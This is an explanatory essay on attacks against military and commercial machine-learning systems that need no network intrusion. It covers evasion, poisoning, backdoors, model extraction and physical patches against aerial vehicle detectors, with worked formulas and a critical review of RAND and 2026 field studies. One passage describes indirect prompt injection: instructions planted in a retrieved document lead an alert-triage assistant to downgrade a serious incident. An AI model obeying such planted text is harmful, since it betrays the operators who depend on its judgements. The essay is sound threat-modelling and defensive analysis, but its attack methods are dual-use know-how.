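# Attacking AI systems without network access, and what it means for national security threat models

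## What does it mean to attack an AI system without access to its network?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how someone can deliberately make a machine-learning system fail or leak information it holds. A machine-learning system is software that gets most of its behaviour from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Armed forces now use such systems to find targets in imagery, sort intelligence and draft paperwork, so the ways an enemy might interfere with them have become a national security problem as well as a research topic.

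An attack without network access exploits the data an AI system takes in from outsiders and needs no unauthorised entry into the computer network on which the target model runs. A camera records whatever is in front of it, and a training set may contain photographs that strangers posted online, so people who never log in can supply much of the system's data. Computer security has mostly concentrated on keeping out intruders who steal a password or exploit a flaw in a server, get into the network, and then copy or change what is there. Machine-learning systems also run on servers, so they face this threat too.

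### A system that finds vehicles

An imaginary system, closely resembling real ones, finds vehicles in drone video. Its core is a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable values called parameters. The model takes in a video frame as a grid of pixel values and outputs boxes, each with a label and a confidence level, such as "truck, 91 percent".

The model learns what a truck looks like from 3,000 metres by example, rather than from a written description. The builder collects many thousands of frames, pays people to draw boxes around the vehicles and label them, and then trains the model by running a procedure that adjusts its parameters until its answers mostly agree with the labels. If $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and $x_i$ is a training image with label $y_i$, then training adjusts $\theta$ to make the total error $\sum_i L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$ small, where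 $L$ measures how wrong a single answer is.

A model learns whatever patterns its training data contains, whether or not the builder wants them, as Lohn (2020) points out in *Hacking AI*, a primer for policymakers from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. If every tank in the training images stands on sand, the model may use sand to identify tanks. Builders also usually download a model that someone else trained on general images and adapt it with their own images, using free code. Lohn's June 2021 follow-up for CSET treats these shared data, code and models as resources that an adversary could poison.

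The builder then installs the finished model on the drone itself or on a server at a ground station. Some models keep learning after this point, and others stay fixed. Either way, the model is now part of a larger system that includes a camera, perhaps a second model that combines the video with radar, and usually an analyst who accepts or rejects each detection before anyone acts on it. Lohn regards this larger system as the attacker's main difficulty. Getting the vision model to classify a bus as a tank achieves little if the radar track looks wrong and the analyst can see that it's a bus.

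### Goals, knowledge, capability and cost

Security specialists group possible harms by whether they affect a system's integrity, confidentiality or availability. Integrity means that the system gives the answers it should; an attack on the drone system's integrity might make it label missile launchers as lorries. Confidentiality means that outsiders can't learn protected information, such as what imagery the system was trained on or how its model works. Availability means that people can use the system when they need it. An attacker can reduce availability with inputs that make a model run very slowly, which researchers call an energy-latency attack.

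The headings overlap a little. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, includes flooding a system with false positives among an attacker's possible goals. Each vehicle the system falsely detects is an integrity failure, but with enough of them, analysts can no longer use the system.

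Whether these attacks are worth worrying about depends on the threat model, a description of who might attack, what they want, what they know, what they can do and what resources an attack would take. The most widely used vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards body NIST. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge, and by the type of system and the stage of its life cycle.

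Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the model and its training, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most use the system as an ordinary user would. In grey-box attacks, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its parameters. They consider black-box attacks the most practical. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test how a system performs in the worst case.

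The paper lists six capabilities an attacker might have against systems like the drone example. The attacker may control some of the training data, the labels on that data, the model's parameters, the source code, or the inputs at the time of use. The sixth is query access, the ability to submit inputs and see the answers.

That taxonomy leaves out the resources an attack requires, which any planner's threat model ought to include. Lohn showed why with a photograph of Healy Hall, Georgetown's best-known building, which a common image classifier labelled a castle with 85.8 percent confidence. After he made pixel changes that were difficult to see, the classifier labelled it a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence. The attack took no more than 20 lines of code and ran in about a second on free hardware.

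For this attack, Lohn had an exact copy of the target model, which he compares to recovering a crashed spy drone and using it to design camouflage against the others. He could also edit the image file directly. Someone hiding a truck from a drone usually has no copy of the model and has to use paint and netting instead of changing pixels. Lohn says that the difficulty of getting an attack in front of the victim varies from case to case. A threat model that recorded only the one second and the 20 lines of code, and not these conditions, would be badly misleading.

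A threat model also separates attacks from ordinary mistakes. If the drone system misses a truck in fog, nobody has attacked it. In *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) argue that security testers should count a system as penetrated when an adversary can feasibly induce behaviour that defeats the system's purpose, even if every server is intact. Their example is an assistant that triages security alerts. An attacker plants instructions in a document that the assistant later retrieves, and the assistant then downgrades a serious incident. A conventional test would find no breach, since nobody stole a credential or altered a database. They also require a feasible path and an explicit threat model before anyone calls such a failure a penetration, which seems right because otherwise every model error would qualify.

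### Where the claim comes from

The technical idea is older than the policy debate. Vassilev and colleagues trace the first poisoning attacks, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from, to work on computer-worm detection in 2006 and spam filtering in 2008. In August 2019, Marcus Comiter made a version of the argument to policymakers in a study for Harvard's Belfer Center, where he imagined someone causing car crashes by putting $1.50 worth of tape on a stop sign.

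The wording about networks comes from Lohn's December 2020 primer, where he wrote that some machine-learning vulnerabilities "require little or no access to the victim's system or network". He added that this gives attackers more opportunities and makes it harder for defenders to notice them. His claim covers only some vulnerabilities, and some of those may still require a little access.

Most of the hedging was gone by March 2022, when Shaun Waterman wrote about Lohn's work in SIGNAL (2022), the magazine of the military communications association AFCEA. Waterman describes machine learning in general as open to attack "even without access to the computer network it runs on". The article also quotes Neal Ziring, then technical director of the National Security Agency's Cybersecurity Directorate. His quoted remarks are narrower than Waterman's claim, though a reader could easily think the NSA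 had endorsed it. Ziring warned that builders who don't track where their data comes from may let in malicious examples, and that an attacker might query a government model to extract facts about it or about the sensitive data behind it.

Waterman also runs two different attacks together. He introduces the fast gradient sign method, which the Stanford cryptographer Dan Boneh had demonstrated in a talk, as a way to make poisoned training images. Smith and Ingram classify it, correctly, as an evasion technique: a way to alter the input to a finished model so that it gives a wrong answer. The formula shows the difference:

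$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y)\right)$$

The attacker takes an image $x$, works out for each pixel which direction of change would increase the model's error, and moves every pixel a small step $\epsilon$ in that direction. The parameters $\theta$ don't change at all. In training, by contrast, the images stay fixed and the parameters move, and a poisoner wants to influence where they end up. (Poisoners can borrow gradient calculations to disguise the images they plant, but that doesn't make the method itself a poisoning attack.)

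The distinction matters for defence. A poisoner has to reach the training data, possibly months before anyone flies the drone, and careful records of where each image came from can help to stop that. Those records do nothing against someone who puts an odd pattern on a vehicle roof after the model is trained. Waterman attributes the whole weakness to the training pipeline, but his opening real-world examples are stickers on roads and speed-limit signs, which fooled finished models. He also describes black-box attackers as having access to the training data, which would make them at least grey-box attackers under NIST's definitions.

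### Breaking in, and crossing an air gap

Attacking an AI system "without access to its network" can mean two things, and people confuse them. The weaker claim is that the attacker doesn't need to break into the network. The stronger claim is that the attack works even on an air-gapped system, which has no data connection to outside networks and receives data and software only by controlled transfer. The stronger claim is the worrying one for a defence ministry that isolates its important systems, but evidence for the weaker claim doesn't establish the stronger one.

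Suppose a company sells the vehicle-finder as an online service. A rival opens an account, submits images, records the answers and trains its own model on the results until that model behaves like the original. This is called model extraction, and Lohn reports that a few hundred or a few thousand observations can be enough to work out how a model functions. The rival uses the service as any paying customer can, without breaking into the company's network.

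If the same model runs on a classified server with no outside connection, the rival cannot send it queries, and the attack fails. Lohn similarly notes that keeping a model on a classified server and showing its outputs only to cleared analysts limits the risk of model stealing, though it also restricts who can use the model. So an attack by query satisfies the modest reading but not the strong one.

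An enemy can, however, alter the scene the system observes. If the enemy changes how a truck looks from above, the drone's camera carries the change into the system, no matter how isolated the servers are, because the drone is meant to look at enemy trucks. Corrupted training images can also get in if the builder collects them from the web and somebody then carries the data set, or the model trained on it, through the controlled transfer. Both attacks are therefore at least possible under the strong reading, though this doesn't establish how often they succeed.

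"Without network access" refers to the target's network, so an operation that meets the description may still involve an ordinary intrusion at a contractor with weaker defences. In his drone example, Lohn suggests that attackers who cannot get hold of a spy drone might guess what kind of model it uses, then, without entering the drone's network, break into the company that designed it to find out.

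Neither reading implies that an attacker would prefer these routes. Smith and Ingram argue that for someone who already has access, conventional cyber attacks on the AI parts of a system are often more practical than mathematical attacks, which is a good reason not to neglect ordinary security. It also follows that ways around the network become relatively more attractive as the network gets harder to break into.

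### Who is in a position to do what

NIST describes attackers' capabilities in abstract terms, but a planner will want to know who could have them. The table pairs each class of attack with the least privileged position from which someone could attempt it. The entries for what the attacker must control mostly follow Vassilev and colleagues; the positions and the answers about air gaps are inferences from those entries. In the table, a backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in the training data. In indirect prompt injection, text in a document acts as an instruction, as with the alert-triage assistant.

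| Attack | What the attacker must control | Least privileged position | Can it reach an air-gapped system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion, prepared on a similar model | The input at the time of use | Someone who can alter the scene | Yes, through the sensor |
| Evasion, refined by repeated queries | The input, plus query access | Customer | No |
| Data poisoning | Part of the training data | Someone who can publish data that the builder collects | Yes, if the data or the resulting model crosses |
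| Backdoor planted through data | Part of the training data, and later the trigger | Someone who can publish data and later alter the scene | Yes, on the same condition |
| Backdoor in a supplied model or code | Parameters or source code, and later the trigger | Component supplier, with someone to place the trigger | Yes, once staff install the component |
| Indirect prompt injection | Material that a language model reads | Someone who can publish documents or web pages | Yes, if staff bring the material in |
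| Model extraction and membership inference | Query access | Customer | No, without an insider |
| Energy-latency attack | Query access | Customer | No, without an insider |
| Copying or editing the deployed model's files | The files themselves | Insider with the right permissions, or intruder | An insider can; a remote intruder has no direct route |

The table lists the minimum position an attacker needs for each attack. An insider can do nearly everything that a customer can, and an intruder who reaches the training data doesn't need to publish material and hope that someone collects it. The table also doesn't show how likely each attack is to succeed. Someone who posts images online to poison a particular defence contractor's training data is in a position to attempt the attack, but the contractor may never collect the images.

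Still, intrusion is the minimum access needed in only one of the table's nine rows, and even there an insider could take the intruder's place. Wherever the table gives an outsider a way across an air gap, the organisation itself brings the attack inside, as light through a lens, images on a disk, a software component or a document that an analyst wanted to read.

### What is exposed in 2026

The drone example resembles the early work of Project Maven, the US military's best-known AI programme, which started in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone surveillance footage. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, is a command-and-control platform built by the software company Palantir. It draws on more than 150 sources, including satellite imagery, drone video, radar and signals intelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*.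 Vision models trained on millions of labelled images mark possible targets, and another component proposes which weapons to assign to them. Palantir says that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story. The story also reports that Maven's software used Claude, a commercial language model from Anthropic, so its machine learning is not limited to image recognition.

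Use of Maven has grown quickly. One Pentagon official quoted in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Another credited Maven with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the Iran campaign. That figure counts strikes in which Maven played some part, and does not show how many of the targets a vision model found first. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, according to Terrill (2026), *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. Its use has also spread beyond intelligence work to supply chains, force readiness and budgeting, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*.

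GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon launched in December 2025, gives military and civilian staff access to commercial language models, first Google's Gemini and later xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* describes staff using them for planning, logistics and administration, with accreditation for sensitive but unclassified information, and reports over 1.7 million unique users in the first nine months. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, claimed in September 2026 that up to 2 million people used the platform each week, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless use jumped within weeks. Both are far higher than the roughly 80,000 people who, by Stanley's estimate, used AI across the department before the platform existed.

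Different people are in a position to attack the two systems. Maven's vision models look at territory that an adversary may control, so the first concern is someone who can alter the scene. GenAI.mil mostly handles text, much of it written by outsiders. Companies train commercial language models partly on public information, according to an ExecutiveGov article on data poisoning. When the Pentagon introduced Gemini on the platform, it advertised a feature that checks answers against cached Google search results, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. The feature is meant to reduce invented answers, but some service members complained that it could compromise data integrity. They have a point, because anyone who can get a web page into Google's results has some chance, probably a small one, of putting text in front of a model that the US military uses every day.

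## Can a system be attacked through its sensors, and does this work outside the laboratory?

Attacks through a system's sensors work outside the laboratory at close range. Researchers have repeatedly made vision models fail by placing physical objects a few metres in front of a camera. The evidence is much weaker for cameras in the air, the relevant case for a system like the drone vehicle-finder. Printed patterns have lowered a detector's confidence from 40 and 60 metres up, but the attacker in that test knew the detector and had photographs of the scene. In a test with more varied conditions, printed patterns never hid a vehicle.

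### Why a small change can flip an answer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered by calculation so that a model gets it wrong. The fast gradient sign method, whose formula appeared earlier, makes one by moving every pixel a small step $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the model's error. Simple arithmetic explains why changes too small to notice can affect a model that only multiplies and adds.

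Suppose a classifier takes 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results to get a score. It answers "truck" if the score is above zero. Some weights are positive and some negative, and their average size, ignoring sign, is 0.02. The attacker sets $\epsilon$ to 0.01, then darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. On average each change moves the score by only 0.0002, but all 10,000 changes push it the same way:

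$$\Delta s = -\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = -0.01 \times 10{,}000 \times 0.02 = -2.0$$

An image that scored 1.0 now scores −1.0. If the model converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function, its confidence that the image shows a truck drops from 73 percent to 27 percent, although no pixel has changed by more than 1 percent of its range.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because the effects of the individual pixel changes mostly cancel out. If every weight had a size of 0.02, random changes of 0.01 would typically shift the score by about 0.02, a hundred times less than the attack. A model can therefore work well with a noisy camera and still fail against an attacker who knows which way to change each pixel.

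Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that neural networks, though not linear, behave almost linearly when their inputs change only slightly, which is enough for the attack to work. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues offered another explanation, arguing that images contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the label, so models learn them and an attacker can alter them. That would also explain transfer, the tendency of an attack designed on one model to work on another, since two models trained on similar images would learn the same patterns. Someone who wants to fool an air-gapped system depends on transfer because they can't test the attack on the real model.

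### What a printed patch has to survive

An attacker outside the network can print a pattern and put it in the scene, but cannot change every pixel of the image by one percent. Such a pattern, called an adversarial patch, covers only a small area of the image, but its designer can change that area as much as they like. The patch must still work after printing, sunlight, air and the camera lens have altered how it appears to the model.

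Distance degrades adversarial patterns the most. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, calculated how much of a pattern remains at altitude. Their decal is two metres wide and 256 dots across. If each pixel in the aerial image covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, it blends about seven dots in each direction ($256 \times 0.056 / 2.0 = 7.17$), and the whole decal is about 36 pixels wide. Detail finer than a pixel is lost before the model receives the image.

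Ink also affects how well a patch works, though less predictably. The team printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and found that the printed colours were on average 46 percent less vivid than the originals. They designed one patch using only colours the printer could produce and another using an idealised palette. The printable patch did better against three of the six conventional segmentation models they tried (models that label every pixel) and worse against several other models. Neither of the two obvious explanations they tested accounted for these mixed results.

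To cope with changes in angle and light, designers optimise the pattern over many simulated views, a method called expectation over transformation:

$$P^* = \arg\min_P \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\left[ S\big(f(t(x, P))\big) \right]$$

Here $P$ is the pattern, $x$ is a photograph of the target, and $t$ pastes the pattern into the photograph with random rotation, size, brightness and so on. $S$ is the detector's confidence that it has found an object. At each step the software pastes in the current pattern, runs the detector, calculates which colour changes would lower $S$, and adjusts the pattern slightly. After thousands of steps, the pattern should work reasonably well across the range of views. Designers often add penalties for colours that printers can't reproduce and for abrupt changes between neighbouring dots.

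A patch designed to work on many vehicles and views succeeds less often than one fitted to a single image. Shrestha and colleagues fitted a separate printable patch to each of 24 simulated images taken from almost directly overhead, and every patch made the model miss the vehicle it was fitted to. A single printable patch designed for all vehicles and views succeeded on only 42 percent of the same images. An attacker who doesn't know where the drone will be needs the general kind, so demonstrations on one chosen image are weak evidence of how well an attack would work in the field.

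### RAND's Jeep in the desert

RAND, a US research organisation that does a lot of work for the Pentagon, tested such an attack with a real vehicle and drone. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett, CSET primer author Andrew Lohn and others, 2022) considers an enemy who wants to hide a valuable vehicle from American surveillance. The researchers assumed that the enemy could change only physical things, because anyone able to edit the drone's images would already be inside the network and could do worse.

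The team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a property in the Californian desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They attached patches to the Jeep and laid others along its route. They gave the attacker full knowledge of three detectors, each adapted to overhead imagery. When they pasted the patches into images digitally, detection scores fell to nearly zero for all three. On the real Jeep, the patches had some effect when the drone was low and stopped working above about 100 feet.

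Members of the same team gave a harsher assessment in a technical paper, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). They could not find a single frame in which a printed patch worked as intended. This is compatible with the RAND report, because the low-altitude effect reported there was that the detectors drew two boxes on the Jeep instead of one, an error that wouldn't hide the Jeep.

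The "detection score" in the digital result is mean average precision, which falls both when a detector misses real vehicles and when it reports vehicles that aren't there. For a detector trained on images of a Humvee, the larger digital patch cut mean average precision from 0.71 to 0.02, but recall, roughly the share of real vehicles found, only fell from 0.77 to 0.73. The detector still found the Humvee but also produced many false alarms. For a detector trained on ordinary cars, recall fell from 0.62 to 0.01.

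Hartnett and colleagues suspect that scale caused the failure in the field. They designed one of their patches to cover an area 48 metres wide in satellite images, then printed it on paper four feet wide, about 40 times smaller in each direction. The drone flew much closer to the ground than a satellite, which made up for some of the difference, but how much varied with its height. In a digital check, shrinking the patch or the image to 89.5 percent of its size cancelled the attack completely.

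The test is decent evidence that patches are fragile, but weaker evidence that they can't work. The team designed only one patch to tolerate changes in size, from half to double, and used none of the other simulated variations the method allows. They trained each detector for one to eight hours on a single graphics card. They acknowledge these limits, but conjecture that even much greater resources would not produce a patch that works in a wide range of real conditions.

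Zhang and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on how well their own patches worked. If a patch fools the detector on 99 percent of frames in a video running at 30 frames a second, the detector still spots the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average. They say this is enough for good tracking software to follow the vehicle.

The calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent, as a note in the report acknowledges, and they won't be. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works on one will probably work on the next. If the detector effectively gets one independent attempt per second, the average gap between detections grows to 100 seconds, and the vehicle has a 55 percent chance of getting through a full minute unseen. With 30 independent attempts per second, that chance would be about one in 70 million. But once the drone reaches an angle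 at which the patch fails, the patch will probably fail for many frames in a row. A high success rate on single images still isn't the same as staying hidden, but the 3.3-second figure is too precise.

### Patches that did work from above

The main contrary evidence comes from Australia. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues put printed posters on the roofs of three cars and, in some trials, laid printed strips on the ground around them. They filmed a street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres (about 130 feet) up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres (about 200 feet). Both heights are well above the point where RAND's patches stopped working.

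The detector's average confidence in the cars fell by 25 to 80 percent, according to the paper's table (85 in its text). Scores for two parked cars fell from above 0.9 to 0.32 and 0.40, below the paper's cutoff of 0.5 for a detection. The detector kept three-quarters of its usual confidence in a white car in the sun, so with that cutoff it would normally still have reported the car.

These posters probably worked when RAND's didn't because of how they were prepared. Du and colleagues designed their patches on 780 photographs of the test street and 500 of the test car park, taken from the same heights as the test footage. They varied rotation, brightness and contrast, and matched the digital patch's size to that of the printed one. Poster size is a less likely explanation, since the roof posters measured about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, smaller than RAND's four-foot square. The training data also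 overlapped, as the Australian team trained its detector on a public set of overhead car images that RAND used for one of its models.

An enemy could sometimes prepare this well, for instance to protect a fixed site under a predictable patrol. Preparing to protect a convoy on unfamiliar roads would be much harder. The attacker in the experiment also had a complete copy of the detector, while an enemy of an air-gapped system would usually have to work from a guess at it. In RAND's separate experiment on small images, attacks built from such a guess still worked quite well, but those attacks were digital.

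Another problem with the Australian numbers is that the team didn't print a random pattern for comparison. In their digital tests, random patterns placed on the roof reduced the detector's confidence by 29 percent on the street and 51 percent in the car park, compared with 71 and 88 percent for the designed patches. Some of the effect on the real cars may therefore have come from covering the roof with a poster, whatever was on it.

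### The 2026 studies

More recent work has added less field evidence than its titles suggest. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, used the same type of detector and the same two scenes as Du and colleagues. Their digital roof patches cut mean average precision from 56 percent to about 6 percent, though a random pattern cut it to 20 percent. Their physical results match those of Du and colleagues, including the number of video frames, and their table credits Du and colleagues for them. The paper therefore doesn't independently confirm the earlier physical results.

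The decal study by Shrestha and colleagues includes a small new physical test. They printed a decal, stuck it on two die-cast model cars, and photographed the cars with and without it, from distances scaled to imitate flight. In the 21 pairs of photographs within the intended range of heights, the detector found the car every time.

Zero successes in 21 attempts doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of 21 straight failures is $(1-p)^{21}$. Setting that to 5 percent gives the highest rate the data can't rule out at the usual level of confidence:

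$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/21} = 0.133$$

Simulation had predicted a success rate of 0.121 for views from nearly overhead, just below the upper bound. Even if that prediction were right, the team would have had about a 7 percent chance of seeing no successes in the 21 pairs. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the pairs came from only seven camera positions. Counting each position as one attempt would raise the bound to about 0.35.

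The researchers warn against applying the bound to full-size vehicles outdoors, since they photographed toys indoors and on a driveway. They also report one success that they left out of the calculation, from the closest camera position, which was equivalent to a height below the range they had set. A success at close range fits their simulation, in which a patch succeeded against one model 69 percent of the time from 19 to 30 metres and under 4 percent from 50 to 63 metres.

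A more useful finding, I think planners would agree, concerns comparison objects.

For every patch, the team also tested a plain, unoptimised design of the same size. Against the study's four object detectors, the optimised patches succeeded 3 to 7 percent of the time and the plain designs 1 to 5 percent. Most of the patches' apparent effect on the detectors came from simply having something on the roof. Optimisation mattered far more against some of the segmentation models.

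Painting the whole vehicle may work better than a patch, because some of the pattern is visible from every side. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, designed a full camouflage by simulating different angles, distances and lighting, and looking for the conditions in which it worked worst. On a 1:24 toy car photographed from 20 to 50 centimetres, the camouflage cut average precision from 0.91 to 0.28. That is equivalent to photographing a real car from roughly 5 to 12 metres, so the result is more relevant to a checkpoint camera than to a drone.

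The target in that test was YOLOv3, a detector from 2018. In simulation, the same camouflage was much less effective against newer models. Average precision fell from 0.90 to 0.74 for DINO and from 0.94 to 0.67 for GLIP. Lou and colleagues didn't optimise a camouflage against either model, so the results show that old attacks transfer poorly to newer detectors, but don't measure how well a purpose-built attack would work.

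### Stickers on roads and signs

The best-known successful attacks on commercial products happened on roads, where cameras get much closer to the target. In 2019 Tencent's Keen Security Lab put a few small stickers on the road and got a Tesla's Autopilot to treat them as a lane marking and steer towards the oncoming lane. In 2020 researchers at the security company McAfee used a short strip of black tape to lengthen the middle bar of the "3" on a 35 mph sign. The camera in a 2016 Tesla read the sign as 85, and the cruise control began to accelerate the car.

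Both tests fooled a complete product without any intrusion into it during the attack, which most academic papers don't achieve. But the McAfee team found that a newer version of the camera didn't make the mistake. The tape was also much cruder than the calculated patterns the researchers had started with, though it was enough to fool the older version.

Later work suggests that such successes don't generalise well. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested published attacks against the sign-reading systems of cars on sale. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, but overall success was much lower than the original papers suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a recognised sign in memory until the car has passed it.

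A car with this kind of memory needs only one correct reading to remember a stop sign, so an attacker trying to hide the sign must fool the camera continuously from the moment the sign comes into view. Making the car react to a sign that isn't there may take only one wrong reading. RAND's 3.3-second argument has the same structure and also applies only to hiding.

### Radar, lidar, sound and radio

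Any sensor that feeds a model gives attackers a similar opening, though cameras get most of the attention. Synthetic aperture radar builds an image by combining echoes collected along an aircraft's or satellite's path, and it works at night. An enemy can add bright spots to the image with corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that bounce radar back towards its source, but can't use a painted pattern.

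Zhang and colleagues simulated reflectors one foot wide and added them to radar images of military vehicles. With a reflector at the centre of each vehicle, the detector's mean average precision fell from 57 percent to 32 percent. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. After the team retrained the detector on images that included reflectors, it scored 56 percent with the reflectors present.

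They conclude that the tactic is a poor one because the defender can train the model to resist it and bright spots attract attention. That seems right for an enemy who uses it repeatedly, but one who needs to hide something only once would benefit from the 25-point drop until somebody noticed and retrained the model. The RAND report estimates that a countermeasure would take days to weeks to develop, and says the time needed to notice an attack depends partly on luck. The study did not test a real reflector in front of a real radar.

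Lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses, can be attacked more directly. In 2023 Yulong Cao and colleagues showed that an attacker could fire a laser at a vehicle's lidar to make it discard the echoes from a real obstacle, so the driving software received no sign of the obstacle. The attack acts on the sensor before any model processes the data, so making the model more robust would do little to stop it.

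An attack on speech software can work on a digital file but fail when the audio is played aloud. Zhang and colleagues recorded the phrase "we plan on retreating" and altered the file so that transcription software wrote "continue forward", although people heard no difference. When they played the altered recording into a microphone and sent it by radio, the attack failed. They also note a newer method that fooled speaker-recognition systems over the air 70 to 100 percent of the time, but those tests took place in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone.

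The researchers then compared this kind of calculated attack with cruder ways of disguising a speaker. The software they tested identified Mandarin speakers correctly 82 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to 70 percent with the calculated attack, 56 percent with added static, and 32 percent with a lower sampling rate. Cutting the sampling rate by just 10 percent reduced accuracy substantially, and listeners couldn't hear the change. RAND uses this comparison to argue that simple methods beat clever ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the calculated attack was built to fool transcription software and the team tested it on speaker identification.

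Some military receivers use models to classify radio signals by their waveform. In 2018, Meysam Sadeghi and Erik Larsson showed in simulation that a calculated disturbance could make such a classifier fail with much less power than ordinary jamming needs. It is less clear whether this would work in real transmission, because the attacker's signal has to arrive at the receiver synchronized with the one it is meant to disguise.

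### Would a camouflage net do better?

RAND concludes overall that patches designed to hide things pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies, because an enemy usually has cheaper, more practical and more effective options. Hartnett and colleagues give the example of a stop sign, which someone could cover with a bag instead of designing an adversarial sticker for it.

I find no direct test of this for vehicles seen from above.

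Neither RAND paper compared a patch with a net or a tarpaulin in the field, and Hartnett and colleagues list this as a gap. The judgement that nets and tarpaulins work better rests on the failure of their patches and on the plausible argument that a net hides a truck from both the model and the analyst who checks its output, whichever model the enemy has bought. A brightly coloured patch on the roof doesn't fool the analyst and may well draw attention to the truck.

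Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch might have to be as large as a football field to work at the distances from which military aircraft and satellites observe. Only a stationary target could use a patch that large, and stationary targets are the easiest to cover with a net or a roof. Moving vehicles, which are harder to conceal by ordinary means, can't carry one.

The argument is weaker when no person looks at the images. RAND's own scenario assumes analysts can examine only a small part of the incoming data, and that people review the detections the AI reports. If a patch prevents the detection, no analyst sees the frame, so it doesn't matter how odd the patch looks. An enemy could also combine both methods by putting a pattern on the outside of an ordinary camouflage net.

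A larger limit is that RAND studied only how to hide targets. It left out decoys, objects that make the system report targets that aren't there, because of time, resources and the sponsor's preference. Armies have long used decoys against people, and decoys also have an advantage against models, because a decoy can waste an analyst's time by fooling the detector on a few frames, while a hidden vehicle has to fool it on almost every frame.

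The technical paper has a little evidence on calculated decoys. When the team photographed their printed patches up close with mobile phones, a detector reported many objects that didn't exist. The same kind of patch produced no false alarms on the Jeep in the desert, so scale seems to be a problem for these decoys as well. An inflatable tank avoids that problem because it looks like a tank at any distance.

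The field results are also limited by the age of the detectors tested. RAND's used a design from 2015, and the Australian test used one from 2018. Newer detectors may resist old patterns better, as the simulations by Lou and colleagues suggest, but a model that can also read might obey a written sign, which would be a new weakness. The results are therefore a reasonable guide to how hard it is to make a printed pattern register on a camera high above it, but a poor guide to how any particular model in service today would respond.

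### Training models to resist

The standard defence, adversarial training, attacks the model while it is learning. For each image, the trainer first looks for the small change $\delta$ that does the most harm, and then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce the error on the altered image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x + \delta), y\big) \right]$$

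In the linear example, the most harmful change shifts the score by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. Training against it therefore pushes the model to drop the thousands of small weights that each help a little and to rely on fewer, stronger cues. This tends to lower accuracy somewhat on ordinary images, and it takes much more computing power because the trainer must construct a new attack at every step.

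After years of work, defences are still only partly effective, even on easy problems. The usual test is CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, which good models classify almost perfectly when nobody attacks them. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74 percent accuracy, 3 points above the previous record, under a standard set of attacks that may change each pixel by about 3 percent of its range. They predicted that larger models and more data would bring slow gains, levelling off near 90 percent. People also scored about 90 percent on the attacked images, partly because some of the images no longer matched their labels.

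Those numbers apply to faint changes spread over the whole picture. A patch makes a large change in one place, so defending against it requires other methods. Some programs look for a suspicious region and blank it out or fill it in before the detector runs. Woo and Lee cite a 2025 benchmark in which success at locating patches did not reliably predict whether the detector then worked properly. Other methods mathematically guarantee that no patch below a certain size can change the answer, as long as the attack stays within the proof's assumptions.

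For overhead imagery, RAND recommends a simpler defence, running detectors on each image at several sizes and comparing the results. A resize to 89.5 percent cancelled a digital patch, which suggests that this could work well against crude attacks. It would probably work less well against a patch optimised over a wide range of sizes. Combining different kinds of sensor should make attacks harder still.

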